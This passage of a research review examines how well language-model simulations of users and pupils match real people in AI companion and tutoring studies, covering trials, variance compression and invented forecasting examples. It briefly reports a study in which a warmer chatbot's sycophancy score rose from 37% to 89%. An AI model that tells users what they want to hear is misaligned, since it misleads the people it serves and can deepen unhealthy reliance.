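| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 for 3 weeks (155 finished) | Replika and word games | No significant effect on loneliness or social health |

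These results are weaker evidence of harmlessness than they look. The smallest trial, with 78 people using Replika and 77 playing games, could reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 SD or more. Fang's trial had no group without a chatbot, so the small drop in loneliness might be due to the season. Kirk's estimate for emotional health is precise to within 0.05 SD, but it compares warm chatbots with cold ones rather than with no chatbot.

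Kirk's trial also suggests that a chatbot's behavior can change greatly without a matching change in users' health. As the team moved the steering vector from coldest to warmest, over a somewhat wider range than the trial used, the model's score for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) rose from 37% to 89%. A judge like the one in Shen's study would probably object to much of this sycophancy. Yet after a month, users of the warm versions were neither better nor worse off on average than users of the cold ones. A poor safety score therefore may not predict how a typical adult will feel after a month, although it may still matter for children, for unusually vulnerable people or over longer periods.

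The trials' results on personal conversations seem to conflict. In Kirk's trial, people who discussed emotional topics came to rely on the chatbot 8.6 points more, on a 100-point scale, than those who discussed politics. In Fang's, people given personal topics became slightly less emotionally dependent than those who chose their own topics. The comparison groups and the questions differed, so both results may be correct. A researcher validating a simulation against human results would have to decide which one to reproduce.

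### Liking fades while attachment grows

Users initially rated the warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. Over the month, they found the warm chatbots less engaging and the cold ones more so, which narrowed the difference to 4 points by the twentieth session. They rated the two about equally helpful throughout.

Attachment developed differently from enjoyment. At the end of each week, participants rated how sad they were that their conversations were over. The warm versions scored about 6 points higher, and the difference grew over the weeks. They also raised people's intention to seek AI companionship in future by about 6 points. Both effects were largest with the moderately warm version rather than the warmest. Extrapolating from the first session would have overestimated how much people would enjoy a warm companion after a month and underestimated how much they would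 miss it.

Over a longer period, whether chatbot use predicts loneliness on average depends on how researchers measure loneliness. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, published in *Psychological Science*, reports a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries. With a single question about emotional isolation, increased use of social chatbots predicted increased loneliness. With a broader and more stable measure of social connection, chatbot use did not predict a loss of connection, but people who felt less connected did go on to use chatbots more. The researchers urge caution because the analyses were exploratory and the study did not assign anyone to use a chatbot. The average increase in loneliness could also mean that most users became a little lonelier or that a few became much lonelier.

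### The people behind the averages

In Fang's trial, the starting measurement of emotional dependence on the chatbot, taken after a week, averaged 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5, with an SD of 0.73. Scores can't fall below 1, only 0.45 under the average, so an SD that large requires a long tail of higher scores. Most people were hardly dependent and a minority were much more so, which the average alone doesn't show.

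Daily use was just as uneven, averaging 5 minutes but ranging from 1 to almost 28. People who used the chatbot more ended the month lonelier, less sociable and more dependent, even after the researchers accounted for their starting scores. But they chose how long to talk, so a bad month may have led to longer conversations instead of the other way round. Loneliness at the start was the strongest predictor of loneliness at the end (a coefficient of 0.88).

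Fang and colleagues also describe four patterns of use, which they call socially vulnerable, technology-dependent, dispassionate and casual. They assembled each pattern from separate statistical associations and note that its features need not occur together in the same person. A researcher who turned the four patterns into personas might therefore simulate people unlike anyone in the study.

Kirk's team classified individuals by fitting separate lines to each person's ratings of liking (how likeable and engaging the chatbot was) and wanting (how sad they were that the week's conversations were over) across the month.

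| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The team sees signs of dependency forming in the 23% of people who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less. The same table shows that wanting rose for 68% and liking fell for 41%, which makes the 23% less striking. If the two changes were unrelated, 28% would fall into this group by chance. The actual share is lower because liking and wanting tended to move together.

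The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more persuasive. For every 23 people given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, about one more showed this pattern. The difference was one in every 11 between people who discussed emotions with a warm chatbot and people who discussed politics with a cold one. The averages for health do not show this effect on a minority of people.

The table records only the direction of each line, so a barely noticeable decline counts the same as a steep one. The estimation method also pulls uncertain cases toward the average, much as a good point forecast does. Since wanting rose on average, the table probably counts some people with flat or erratic ratings as having rising wanting. Most of that rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, so it may be weak evidence of how attachment would develop in people who keep theirs.

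The researchers also measured behavior. At the end of the study, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot, which took unpaid time, or leave at once. About 44% said goodbye. They had reported more sadness at the end of their conversations than those who left (66 points compared with 36).

### Who reports being affected

In Guingrich and Graziano's trial, Replika users who attributed more feelings, consciousness and other human qualities to the chatbot reported larger effects on their social lives (a correlation of 0.52), and by day 21 the effects they reported were much more positive (0.71). However, their scores on a separate scale of social health were unrelated to how humanlike they found the chatbot. Some of the correlation may also reflect how people use rating scales, since people who played word games also reported larger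 effects if they saw the games as more humanlike (0.33).

A person may sincerely report that a companion improved their relationships even when a broader questionnaire shows no change. A simulation could therefore predict the user's verdict well and the questionnaire result badly, or the reverse.

The trial also suggests how predictable such differences are. A regression that selected 20 characteristics explained 75% of the variation in how humanlike people found Replika. That is a lot of predictors for 78 people, and a more cautious method kept six and explained about 35%. Both models included the desire for social connection and existing attitudes to AI. The researchers classed 31 users as psychologically vulnerable, based on traits such as loneliness and low self-esteem. These users did not report larger effects than the other 47, although a difference could easily go undetected in groups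 this small.

Most Replika users stopped using the app after the trial. Of the 65 who answered a follow-up survey four weeks later, 14 had continued at all and six were still using it. Among the word-game players, 40 of 65 had continued. Few of the Replika users would ever have used a companion for ten years, so a long-term simulation needs to model dropout correctly before researchers can use it to study those who stay.

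Surveys of established users have the opposite problem, because they leave out people who gave up. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), in *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship*, surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots. Their statistical model explained about half the variation in loneliness, using factors such as neuroticism, social network size and problematic use. The amount of use did not directly predict loneliness. They identified seven user profiles with very different outcomes, including people who gained social confidence and people at risk of further isolation.

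The survey measured people only once, so it can't establish that the chatbots caused these outcomes, but it provides a rough target for simulations. If a persona contained every factor in the model, about half of the variation in loneliness should remain among people with the same persona. Far less variation remained in Suchecki and Florès's simulations of life satisfaction, a comparable question.

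### Simulated users are easier to please

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated and real chatbot users directly, though on practical tasks instead of companionship. In the study, 451 people played customers who wanted to change a flight or return a purchase, and 31 language models played the same customers with the same AI agent. Three different people completed each of the 165 tasks.

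The simulated customers were more polite, more forthcoming and more alike than real ones. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people, and only 1% of its messages had three words or fewer, against 29% for people. It tended to give its details in complete sentences, while a real participant typed a name and a postcode. Real customers also complained more when something went wrong. These differences made the agent's job easier, and it succeeded on up to 77.8% of tasks with simulated customers, compared with 63.6% with people.

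Zhou and colleagues also had models rate conversations that people had already rated. The detailed results for GPT-5.1 are more mixed than the abstract, which describes the simulated feedback as "uniformly more positive". GPT-5.1 rated the agent as far more humanlike than people did, by 1.11 points on a three-option question. Its ratings were also 0.83 points higher on a five-option question about willingness to use the agent again, but slightly lower than people's on whether the agent had completed the task. The positive bias is therefore strongest on how the interaction felt, which matters most with a companion. Peng's digital twins were similarly lenient toward technology.

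The people in this study were also playing a role, with no real holiday at stake. Real customers might be harsher, which would widen the gap. On Zhou's overall index, the best simulator scored 76.0 and a second group of people scored 92.7. The index mainly compares average behavior, so a simulator could score well even if all its customers behaved identically.

Asking for more realistic behavior did not solve the problem. On 50 of the tasks, the team told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on those tasks. But the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people, and the overall score dropped from 70.9 to 64.6.

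Simulated users also misjudge when to trust an AI. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) used language models to repeat an experiment in which 50 people saw the beginning of an AI's answer and decided whether to rely on it or look the answer up. People relied on confident answers 83 to 90% of the time, depending on the subject, and on hesitant ones 6 to 15% of the time. One small model, Phi 3.5 mini, relied on hesitant answers 66 to 93% of the time, while another never relied on any answer. The most accurate of the larger models was off by an average of 22.5 percentage points.

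That model also misjudged how much reliance varied between subjects, such as law and algebra. Its estimates of these differences were off by 8.3 points on average, while assuming no differences would have given an error of 4.6. Wang and Hu tested only open models with up to 72 billion parameters, so stronger models may do better. Still, a simulated user who relies on everything or on nothing is a poor starting point for studying growing dependence on a companion.

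*PRISM-X* (2026) reports experiments on personalized models with human and simulated users. In one analysis, 530 people rated several kinds of personal data, including chat histories and physiological data. Consistent differences between people made up 36 to 47% of the variance left after accounting for the kind of data. Simulated users would need lasting differences of a similar size to match the human results.

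None of the studies described here gave real and simulated users the same companion for several weeks and compared how much their judgments varied. Kirk's trial could provide the human data for that comparison, since almost 2,000 people rated five versions of one chatbot in up to 20 sessions each.

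## Simulated pupils, and what tutoring trials found

Simulations of tutoring are easier to check than simulations of companionship, because schools already test what pupils have learned. Researchers use simulated pupils to train AI tutors, to compare tutors before any child uses them, and to give new teachers practice. In trials with real pupils reported in 2026, results ranged from more than a year's extra progress in math to lower grades. A useful simulation would have to produce both outcomes and correctly predict which pupils would have each.

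### How researchers build a simulated pupil

The simplest simulated pupil is a prompt telling a model to answer as, say, a 12-year-old who struggles with fractions. Richer versions add the pupil's earlier answers, an estimate of ability or a list of misconceptions. In *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026) propose grading each system by how precisely it defines what the pupil knows. At the lowest of five levels, the developer defines nothing and the model improvises. At the highest, records of real learners determine both what the pupil knows and how that changes with teaching.

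Yuan's team describes the main obstacle as a competence paradox. Developers train a model to answer correctly, but researchers then ask it to make a particular child's mistakes. A child who adds fractions by adding the numerators and denominators separately will get 2/5 for 1/2 + 1/3, and will make the same mistake on the next problem. A model playing that child can still use the correct method, so it may make the mistake once and then solve the next problem correctly.

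Training also makes models cooperative, so the pupils they simulate read every hint and stay on the subject. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI tutors, cites interviews in which teachers found simulated pupils unrealistically attentive and noticed that they all used equally sophisticated language. If every simulated pupil is articulate and attentive, they can differ only in the traits that the prompts mention, and Yuan and colleagues warn that models tend to turn those traits into stereotypes.

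Most of these faults make the tutor look better than it is, because a capable and willing pupil is easy to teach. Better prompts have not fixed them. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated pupils with real ones in recorded math tutoring. Prompted models did poorly, and models trained on real dialogues did much better but still fell well short. *BEAGLE* (2026) uses statistical models instead of the language model for some decisions. One, fitted to real students' logs, determines when the simulated learner plans, acts or reflects, and another limits which concepts the learner can use.

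### Pupils with ADHD profiles

If a simulated pupil changes character halfway through a course, a researcher could mistake the change for an effect of the teaching. Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) tested for such changes in *LLM-Based Educational Simulation*, using profiles based on symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Five models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.1, played students with high, moderate or low levels of symptoms, using three differently worded prompts. A default version received only the instruction "You are a student".

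The team measured each persona in two ways. The model filled in an ADHD questionnaire as the student, and three of the five models rated the student's behavior from the text without being told the assigned profile. Both scores run from 0 to 36. In a check on 20 texts, the models' ratings agreed closely with those of five psychologists.

In the first experiment, each model wrote about a typical school day and then filled in the questionnaire, 50 times for each combination of profile and prompt. Students with the high profile rated themselves at 30.2 on average, with an SD of only 1.79. The team counts this as good stability, which is right if every run represents the same student. If the runs represent different students with severe symptoms, the low SD is a sign of variance compression. Moderate profiles varied more (an SD of 5.04), but part of that spread comes from differences between models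 and prompts rather than between students.

The second experiment followed 3,952 conversations of nine turns each and measured the persona after every third turn. The questionnaire ran on a copy of the conversation, so the answers could not affect later turns. In open conversations about school or work, the students' descriptions of themselves hardly changed, but their visible symptoms faded.

| Change from the first to the last measurement, school conversations | Self-rating | Observers' rating |
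|---|---|---|
| High profile, open conversation | 0.1 | −4.0 |
| Moderate profile, open conversation | −0.3 | −2.8 |
| High profile, scripted questions | 0.0 | −0.1 |

Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues suggest two possible explanations for the decline in the simulated students' symptoms. The model's training could pull a restless student toward focused, obliging answers, though the study did not measure compliance. Alternatively, the conversation may have moved on to topics where symptoms don't show. The scripted version gives some support to the second explanation, since its questions kept returning to lectures, group work and homework, and the decline disappeared. But such questions may also just prompt the model to produce the symptoms again.

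The student in these conversations was talking to a friend, not a tutor. The experiment also had no human comparison group, and real students with ADHD might also mention their difficulties less as a chat goes on. So the experiment is good evidence that a persona's behavior can change while its self-description stays the same, but it doesn't show whether the change is unrealistic.

### Training on real learners' records

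Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *StudentSim*, built a separate simulator for each of 60 real learners: 30 chess players, 15 people learning to write in English and 15 math students. One person's records are too few to train a model on, so the team first trained a base model for each subject on the pooled records of 100 or 200 other learners, then adapted a copy to each individual. The adaptation used 1,000 records per chess player but only 73 per English learner.

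They scored the simulators on fidelity, meaning how well a simulator's answers match the learner's own, and on responsiveness, meaning how often the simulator reaches the corrected answer after reading a tutor's guidance. The table shows the chess results. Maia2 is a model that predicts human moves from a player's skill level and can't read advice.

| | Fidelity | Responsiveness |
|---|---|---|
| StudentSim | 0.51 | 0.91 |
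| GPT-5.4, prompted | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Maia2 | 0.45 | 0.27 |

The fidelity result is impressive compared with GPT-5.4, which picked the player's actual move less than a quarter of the time, but Maia2 came within six points of it without distinguishing between players of the same skill.

Responsiveness is the more doubtful measure, because it scores a simulator on reaching the right answer rather than on reacting as the learner would. A perfect simulation of someone who ignores half of all advice would score about 0.5. For chess and math, a language model wrote the guidance and a chess engine or an answer key supplied the corrected answer, so that test includes no real learner's reaction. Yang and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that a simulator used to train a tutor has to respond to teaching. That is reasonable for training, but a simulator that accepts 91% of corrections may, like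 other simulated pupils, be too easy to teach.

The team used one simulator to train a chess tutor. Expert players rated this tutor's advice as more accurate and more personalized than advice from a tutor trained with GPT-5.4 as the simulated student, but nobody measured whether players improved.

### Realistic pupils who miss most of the class

Radmehr, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *To Align Long, Plan Short*, aimed to simulate students who keep to one style of working throughout a long task. They used records from a physics game, in which some students took more than 100 actions, and from a simulated pharmacy where students practice diagnostic conversations. They grouped the pharmacy students into five behavior profiles and used six existing profiles for the game.

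The ALPS system has two components: a planner that uses the student's profile to set what the student will do in the next stretch of the task, and a generator that then selects the individual actions. The simpler alternative is to select every action directly from the profile, but this gives the model many more chances to produce an action that doesn't fit the profile.

Radmehr's team compared 100 simulated students per profile with real students whose records they had held back. Density measures how often simulated students behave much like a real student. Coverage is the share of real students who behave much like at least one simulated student. The team also used a language model and a set of fixed rules to check whether each simulated student looked realistic and fitted the profile. The results below are for the pharmacy.

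| | Density | Coverage | Passed the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, action by action | 22.5% | 2.2% | 39.6% |
| ALPS, prompted | 76.0% | 9.7% | 95.6% |
| ALPS, trained on examples from a larger model | 82.2% | 26.0% | 96.1% |
| ALPS, trained on 140 real students | 64.9% | 51.0% | 72.7% |

The second row is a clear example of variance compression. Almost every simulated student passed as realistic, yet together the 500 resembled fewer than one in ten of the real students. A teacher inspecting them one at a time would find little wrong. Training on real records raised coverage to about half of the real students, although more of the simulated students then failed the realism check. Coverage of the worst-covered profile was still only 16%.

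High coverage isn't enough either. In the physics game, a small model prompted to choose one action at a time covered 69% of the real students, but only 7% of its simulated students passed the check.

Both prompted versions in the table used GPT-OSS, an open model with 120 billion parameters, while the trained versions used one with 8 billion, so model size can't explain the gain in coverage. The profiles are fixed, so ALPS simulates how students work but not how tutoring changes them.

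### When a small error changes the best tutor

A developer may not need perfectly simulated pupils, as long as the simulation picks the better of two tutors. In their review, Adak and colleagues warn that even this can fail over long periods, because small biases in a simulator can build up and distort the ranking. They raise this concern when discussing EduClaw-Bench, a test by Unggi Lee and colleagues (2026) in which AI tutors teach simulated learners for 30 days, but they don't present it as a finding by Lee's team. Almost none of the tutors in the test kept up strong teaching for the whole period, according to Edtech Insiders' *New Tutoring Benchmarks Continue to Reveal Gaps in AI Models*.

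The concern is sound in principle, as a small example shows. Tutor A teaches three new facts per session and never reviews. Tutor B teaches two and spends the rest of the session on review, so its pupils forget nothing. Real pupils taught by A forget 5% of what they know between sessions, but simulated pupils, who are too able, forget only 1%. If a pupil learns g facts per session and forgets a share f between sessions, the number known after t sessions is

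g × (1 − (1 − f)ᵗ) / f.

| Facts known | After 5 sessions | After 30 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Tutor A, real pupils | 13.6 | 47 |
| Tutor A, simulated pupils | 14.7 | 78 |
| Tutor B, both | 10 | 60 |

After five sessions the simulation is off by about 8% and ranks the tutors correctly. After 30 it recommends the wrong one.

*RankCert* (Kadir, 2026) measured how much the choice of learner model matters. It used five statistical models of learning, all of which had passed a test of predicting real students' answers, to choose among eight ways of tutoring. In the subject area with the least agreement, two models picked the same winner only 27% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random picks. Models that predicted answers better were hardly more likely to agree on the best way of tutoring. In half of the scenarios, the leading options were nearly tied or the models were meant to conflict,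 so 27% is probably lower than a developer would usually see. The study did not test language models, but nothing about the problem is specific to statistical ones.

Different simulators sometimes give similar results. *PEARL* (2026) trained a tutor to teach by asking questions and tested it with three simulated students. With all three, the trained tutor scored 11.0 to 14.9 points higher than its untrained version, which is a large difference. The simulators may also share the same faults, in which case their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

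### Three trials with real students

*Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (Google DeepMind, 2026) reports the best result. Eight weeks of teacher-led work with Google's Gemini tutor raised math scores by 0.26 SD, which is more than a year of typical progress there. That would move a pupil from the 50th to about the 60th percentile. The strongest pupils gained most, so the gap between pupils widened. Google was testing its own product, which is a reason to want a replication.

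In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee over two years. Pupils used Khan Academy, an online practice site, with its AI tutor, Khanmigo. Their gains were small and similar to those from Khan Academy without the tutor. The trial is a good test of making an AI tutor available in a school, but pupils seldom used Khanmigo, so the results are weak evidence of how it affects those who talk to it.

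*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared sections of the same course across 30 instructors at a US university and found that access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 SD, enough to move an average student to about the 36th percentile.

*Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a similar contrast between two studies. An AI assistant undermined college students' engagement and hurt their grades, while a little AI-supported math practice may have helped struggling middle schoolers. The middle-school result contrasts with the one from Sierra Leone, where the strongest pupils gained most. Who benefits apparently depends on the tutor and the classroom, so a developer can't rely on a fixed rule that weak pupils gain less when building a simulation.

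### Which differences a simulated class could show

Simulators like StudentSim already give each learner a different starting point, so a simulated class could show strong pupils gaining more than weak ones. But the difference in gains depends on how often weaker pupils fail to follow an explanation. A simulator trained to accept nearly every correction will make such failures rare, so it will probably understate the difference and show all pupils improving by a similar amount.

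Pupils who don't use a tutor are harder to simulate, because nearly all of these simulations begin with the pupil already in conversation. Suppose a tutor raises scores by 0.3 SD for pupils who use it, and one in ten does. The average gain across the school is 0.03 SD, but a simulation in which everyone uses the tutor would predict 0.3. A researcher could let simulated pupils decide each day whether to open the tutor, but the rate of use would have to come from real schools, because a cooperative model would probably open it too often.

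The university result may be the hardest to reproduce. A real student can use an assistant to finish an assignment with less thought, and then do badly when the assistant is gone. Yuan and colleagues distinguish between pupils who seek help to learn, those who want the task done for them, and those who avoid help. They warn that models default to the cooperative kind. Simulated students also have no other courses, jobs or friends competing for their time, so they gain nothing from taking a shortcut. Unless the designers give them a reason to take one, the tutor will probably appear to help a simulated class.

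### Scores and the learner's own verdict

Test scores and grades do not measure whether learners were glad to have been taught by AI. A student might be grateful for the hours saved even if their grade fell, and one whose scores rose might have preferred a human teacher.

Some short-term evidence suggests that students' experience of tutoring may not match how much they learn. Adak and colleagues cite a 2024 trial of a conversational tutor called Ruffle&Riley, in which students were more engaged than those who simply read the material but did not learn significantly more. Researchers have also begun to compare simulated and real learners' opinions of feedback, as in *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?* (2026), but judging a piece of feedback is very different from judging years of schooling.

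Nobody has yet grown up with an AI tutor, so there is no evidence of how people judge the experience years later. Even the evidence on lasting learning is thin. Of the 88 studies that Adak's team coded, ten measured what human learners gained, and only one tested whether they retained it or could apply it to new material. The review has five levels of evidence, from the quality of a tutor's replies up to lasting learning, and none covers what learners later think of the experience.

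The ADHD study gives a reason for caution about relying on simulated pupils' self-reports. The default students, whose prompt never mentioned ADHD, rated themselves at 18.2 out of 36, about the same as students with the moderate profile, while observers rated their behavior at 4.4. Self-ratings also did not fall when visible symptoms faded during a conversation. A simulated pupil's assessment of ten years of AI tutoring may likewise depend more on the wording of the persona and the question than on what happened in the simulated lessons.

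## How narrowed simulations distort a long-term forecast

Someone deciding whether to release an AI companion would want to know how many users, and which ones, will regret using it five years later. No study has tested such a forecast, but the errors researchers have measured over shorter periods show how it could go wrong.

### Errors that recur and errors that vary

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Identity Essentialism in LLM Agents with Longitudinal Life Trajectories*, simulated 100 members of Understanding Society, a UK household panel, across fifteen waves. When simulated members had only a fixed profile, those in the same group were too alike. The team then gave each one a record of the real person's life events, partly through the prompt and partly through a small set of extra model weights trained for that person alone. This closed 25 to 37% of the gap between simulated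 and human variety within groups, depending on the model. However, randomly chosen events produced a third to a half of that improvement, so some of the added variety came from having any history, accurate or not.

The table compares this study with others that bear on long-term forecasts, from the shortest period to the longest.

| Study | Subject | Period | Spread within groups | Difference between groups | Stability of individuals |
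|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suchecki and Florès | Europeans' attitudes | One moment | 18–32% of the human residual variance | Too large on most questions, too small on some | One model repeated 70% of its answers; no human retest |
| Bang and colleagues | US political opinions | Ten days in the main survey | SD 0.41–0.91 times the human SD | Party gap 1.4–2.2 times the real one | With basic profiles, 0.52 times the human reliability for Qwen and 0.98 for Gemma |
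| Shen and colleagues | Talks with an AI companion | 30 simulated days | Unknown, with one run per character | No human comparison | No human comparison |
| Lin and colleagues | US consumer confidence | Eight weeks | Not in the main results | Changes tracked well, the largest exaggerated | Hardly any success at predicting who changed |
| Ziems and colleagues | Older Americans' later answers | Eight years | Not measured | Not measured | 65% of answers correct; spread of change not measured |
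| Wang and colleagues | UK panel members' answers | Fifteen yearly waves | Too small, less so with life histories | Too large in a separate test on the World Values Survey | Mix of changes between waves unlike the human one |

Wherever these studies compared simulated and real members of the same group, the simulated ones were too alike. The loss of variance can be much larger than the table shows. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026), simulated answers to World Values Survey questions kept only 23 or 24% of the human SD on average, depending on the sampling method. They kept 66 to 70% of the human spread on homosexuality, which the models seemed to have learned is a live moral dispute in Singapore. If models reproduce disagreement mainly where their training data describes it, they will tend to miss disagreements that have yet to arise among companion users.

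Other prediction methods also narrow the spread, sometimes more than language models do. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026), language models kept about 84% of the variety in human answers, while a random forest, a statistical method that combines many decision trees, kept 72%. The random forest still predicted more answers correctly (58%, compared with 52% for the best language model). A narrow spread is a problem when the predictions are used to count unhappy users, but not when they are used as a best guess about each person.

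The other two errors have no consistent direction. Simulated gaps between groups can be far too small or more than twice the real size, and simulated people can change too much or too little. A researcher can expect a simulation to understate individual differences, but needs human data to know whether it understates or overstates group gaps and stability.

Larger models may not solve the problem for the people who matter most here. When Ziems and colleagues tested models on psychology experiments, larger models helped less reliably on several tasks with unusual or very mixed populations, including studies of mental illness and amnesia. After fine-tuning on people's choices, larger models improved on one such task, so the right training data may help.

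None of the studies in the table directly compares how much the rate of change varies among real people with how much it varies among simulated people. Over several years, this variation can matter more than the spread at the start.

### An invented example over five years

The numbers in this example are invented. Users judge an AI companion on a scale where 0 is neutral and anything below −1 counts as regret. The average judgment is +1 in every year, and the simulation reproduces this average. At the start, users' judgments have an SD of 1, and their yearly rates of change have an SD of 0.3. In the simulation, these SDs are 0.8 and 0.1. The 0.8 is in the range that Bang's team found within political parties, but no study supports 0.1 or any other value for the simulated SD of the rates of change.

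If people's starting points are unrelated to their rates of change, the variance in year t is

start variance + t² × rate variance.

In year five, this gives 1 + 25 × 0.09 = 3.25 for people and 0.64 + 25 × 0.01 = 0.89 for the simulation. The table assumes that judgments follow a normal distribution.

| Year | SD, people | SD, simulation | Ratio | Regret, people | Regret, simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
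| 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 2.3% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 1.04 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 1.80 | 0.94 | 0.52 | 13% | 1.7% |
| 10 | 3.16 | 1.28 | 0.40 | 26% | 5.9% |

By year five, the simulation misses nearly nine out of ten people with regrets, although its average is exactly right. Most of this error comes from too little variation in people's rates of change. Correcting only the starting spread would raise the simulated share of people with regrets from 1.7% to 3.7%, while correcting only the spread of rates would raise it to 12%. Most studies of simulated respondents compare answers at one moment, so they test the starting spread, which matters less in this example.

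The result depends on assuming that starting points and rates of change are unrelated. If the most enthusiastic users tend to cool and the least enthusiastic to warm up (a correlation of −0.5), 6.5% of people regret the companion in year five. If early differences tend to grow instead (a correlation of +0.5), 18% do. Judgments may also level off or change suddenly after one bad experience, which a steady yearly rate doesn't capture.

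A wrong average would add to the error. Simulated users are often too easy to please, and if their average were +1.5 instead of +1, only 0.4% would show regret in year five. Combining models might not help, because models can share a bias. The two models in Suchecki and Florès's study erred in the same direction on 12 of the 15 questions.

### Which users appear to be at risk

Now suppose half of the users are lonely when they start, and lonely users end up one point less satisfied on average than the others. Within each group, the SD in year five is 1.80 for people and 0.94 in the simulation, as before.

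| | Average, lonely and other users | Regret, lonely users | Regret, other users |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.5 and 1.5 | 20% | 8% |
| Simulation with the correct gap | 0.5 and 1.5 | 5.6% | 0.4% |
| Simulation with a shrunken gap | 0.9 and 1.1 | 2.2% | 1.3% |
| Simulation with an exaggerated gap | 0 and 2 | 14% | Under 0.1% |

If a simulation shrinks the gap between lonely users and everyone else, a company would see little reason to give lonely users extra protection. If it exaggerates the gap, the company's estimate for lonely users would be closer to the truth, but everyone else would look safe, even though they make up nearly 30% of the people with regrets.

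The simulation with the correct gap is misleading too. It makes lonely people 14 times as likely as others to regret the companion, when they are really about two and a half times as likely. Missing variety within groups is enough to make a widespread risk look confined to one group. A company that checked the group averages against a survey would find an exact match and still draw the wrong conclusion about whom to protect.

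Checking the overall average is even less informative. When Lin and colleagues removed the details of households' identities and finances from their simulation of consumer confidence, its typical error on the national index hardly changed, from 3.84 to 3.85 points. But the average correlation between simulated and real changes in group gaps fell from 0.34 to 0.09. About 200 simulated households were enough to track the national index, whereas the estimates of group gaps kept improving up to about 1,200.

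### Matching the spread with noise

A researcher who notices the narrow spread might add random variation to every answer until the simulated SD matches the human one each year. In the invented example, this raises the simulated share with regrets in year five to the correct 13%.

In the noisy simulation, the wrong people make up that 13%, and they change from year to year. More than 99% of the real people who regret the companion in year four still regret it in year five, because both judgments result from the same slow decline. Only about 27% of the simulated people who regret it in year four still do in year five.

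| | People | Noisy simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Regret in year five | 13% | 13% |
| Regret in both years four and five | 10% | 2.7% |
| Regret in at least one of the two years | 13% | 21% |

In the simulation, too many users are unhappy at some point and too few stay unhappy. Momentary noise in real answers would make real people look somewhat less consistent, but a researcher using the simulation would still mistake lasting harm for passing moods.

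The fixed hidden traits that Bang and colleagues propose would keep the same simulated people unhappy from year to year. But because the traits never change, they would not make people differ more over time. If the traits restored the starting SD to 1 and nothing else changed, the share with regrets would stay at 2.3% every year.

### Estimating the effect of a safer design

Companies would often use a forecast to compare two versions of a companion. Suppose a version that encourages users to see their friends raises everyone's judgment in year five by half a point. Among real people, the share with regrets falls from 13% to 8%, a drop of about five users in every hundred. In the original simulation, it falls from 1.7% to 0.4%, a drop of about one in every hundred. The simulation therefore greatly understates the benefit of the safer design, even when it predicts the average effect correctly.

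The simulated effect on the average may also be wrong, even if the spread is realistic. If every simulated user of the safer version gave an answer one point higher, the estimated effect would change by one point but the spread would stay the same.

Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested whether more realistic simulations estimate the effects of interventions more accurately. They had three small models simulate 59,508 participants in a 62-country experiment on 11 ways of encouraging people to believe in climate change, support climate policies and take action. They measured realism mainly by how far each simulated answer was from the real participant's answer, then compared the simulated effect of each intervention with the real one.

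The models' errors on realism were only 7% larger than those of two regressions fitted to human answers, but their errors on the effects were 2.1 times as large. Across countries, the correlation between the two kinds of error was only 0.10, so good realism in a country barely predicted how accurate the effects were there.

Choosing a prompt for its realism could make the estimated effects less accurate. The most realistic prompt, which included the answers of six similar real people from the same country and experimental condition, increased the error in the effects in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku, the error in the effect on action rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points on a 100-point scale. A prompt that had the model reason from a person's values to their behavior reduced the error in eight of nine combinations, but a researcher judging only by realism would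 have had no clear reason to choose it.

Li and Ji suggest that models tie behavior too closely to attitudes. The correlation between belief in climate change and action was 0.11 among people and 0.39 in GPT-4o-mini's basic simulation. This can't be the whole explanation, because the reasoning prompt raised the correlation to 0.75 and still gave the most accurate effects. The study also provides little direct evidence about spread, since its main measure of realism is individual error. But it shows that a simulation can pass a common test of realism and still fail at its intended task.

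Simulations may be better at ranking effects than at estimating their size. In Bang's test with news items, the effects in Qwen's basic simulation correlated at 0.85 with the human effects across topics, but they were far too large. A company could use such a simulation to choose which designs to test on people, but not to estimate how many users each design would help.

### When the treatment changes the imagined person

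Random assignment gives both groups in a real trial the same kinds of people. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, argue that simulations don't guarantee this. A persona leaves most of a person's traits unspecified, and the model fills them in from everything in the prompt, including the treatment. For example, a model playing a 30-year-old man may play a serious athlete if the AI health coach uses technical language, and a less active man if the coach speaks in general terms.

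The average simulated judgment of a version A is

Σ (judgment of a person of type X using A) × P(X | persona, A),

summed over all types of people. In a real trial, the last term would be P(X | persona), which is the same for every version.

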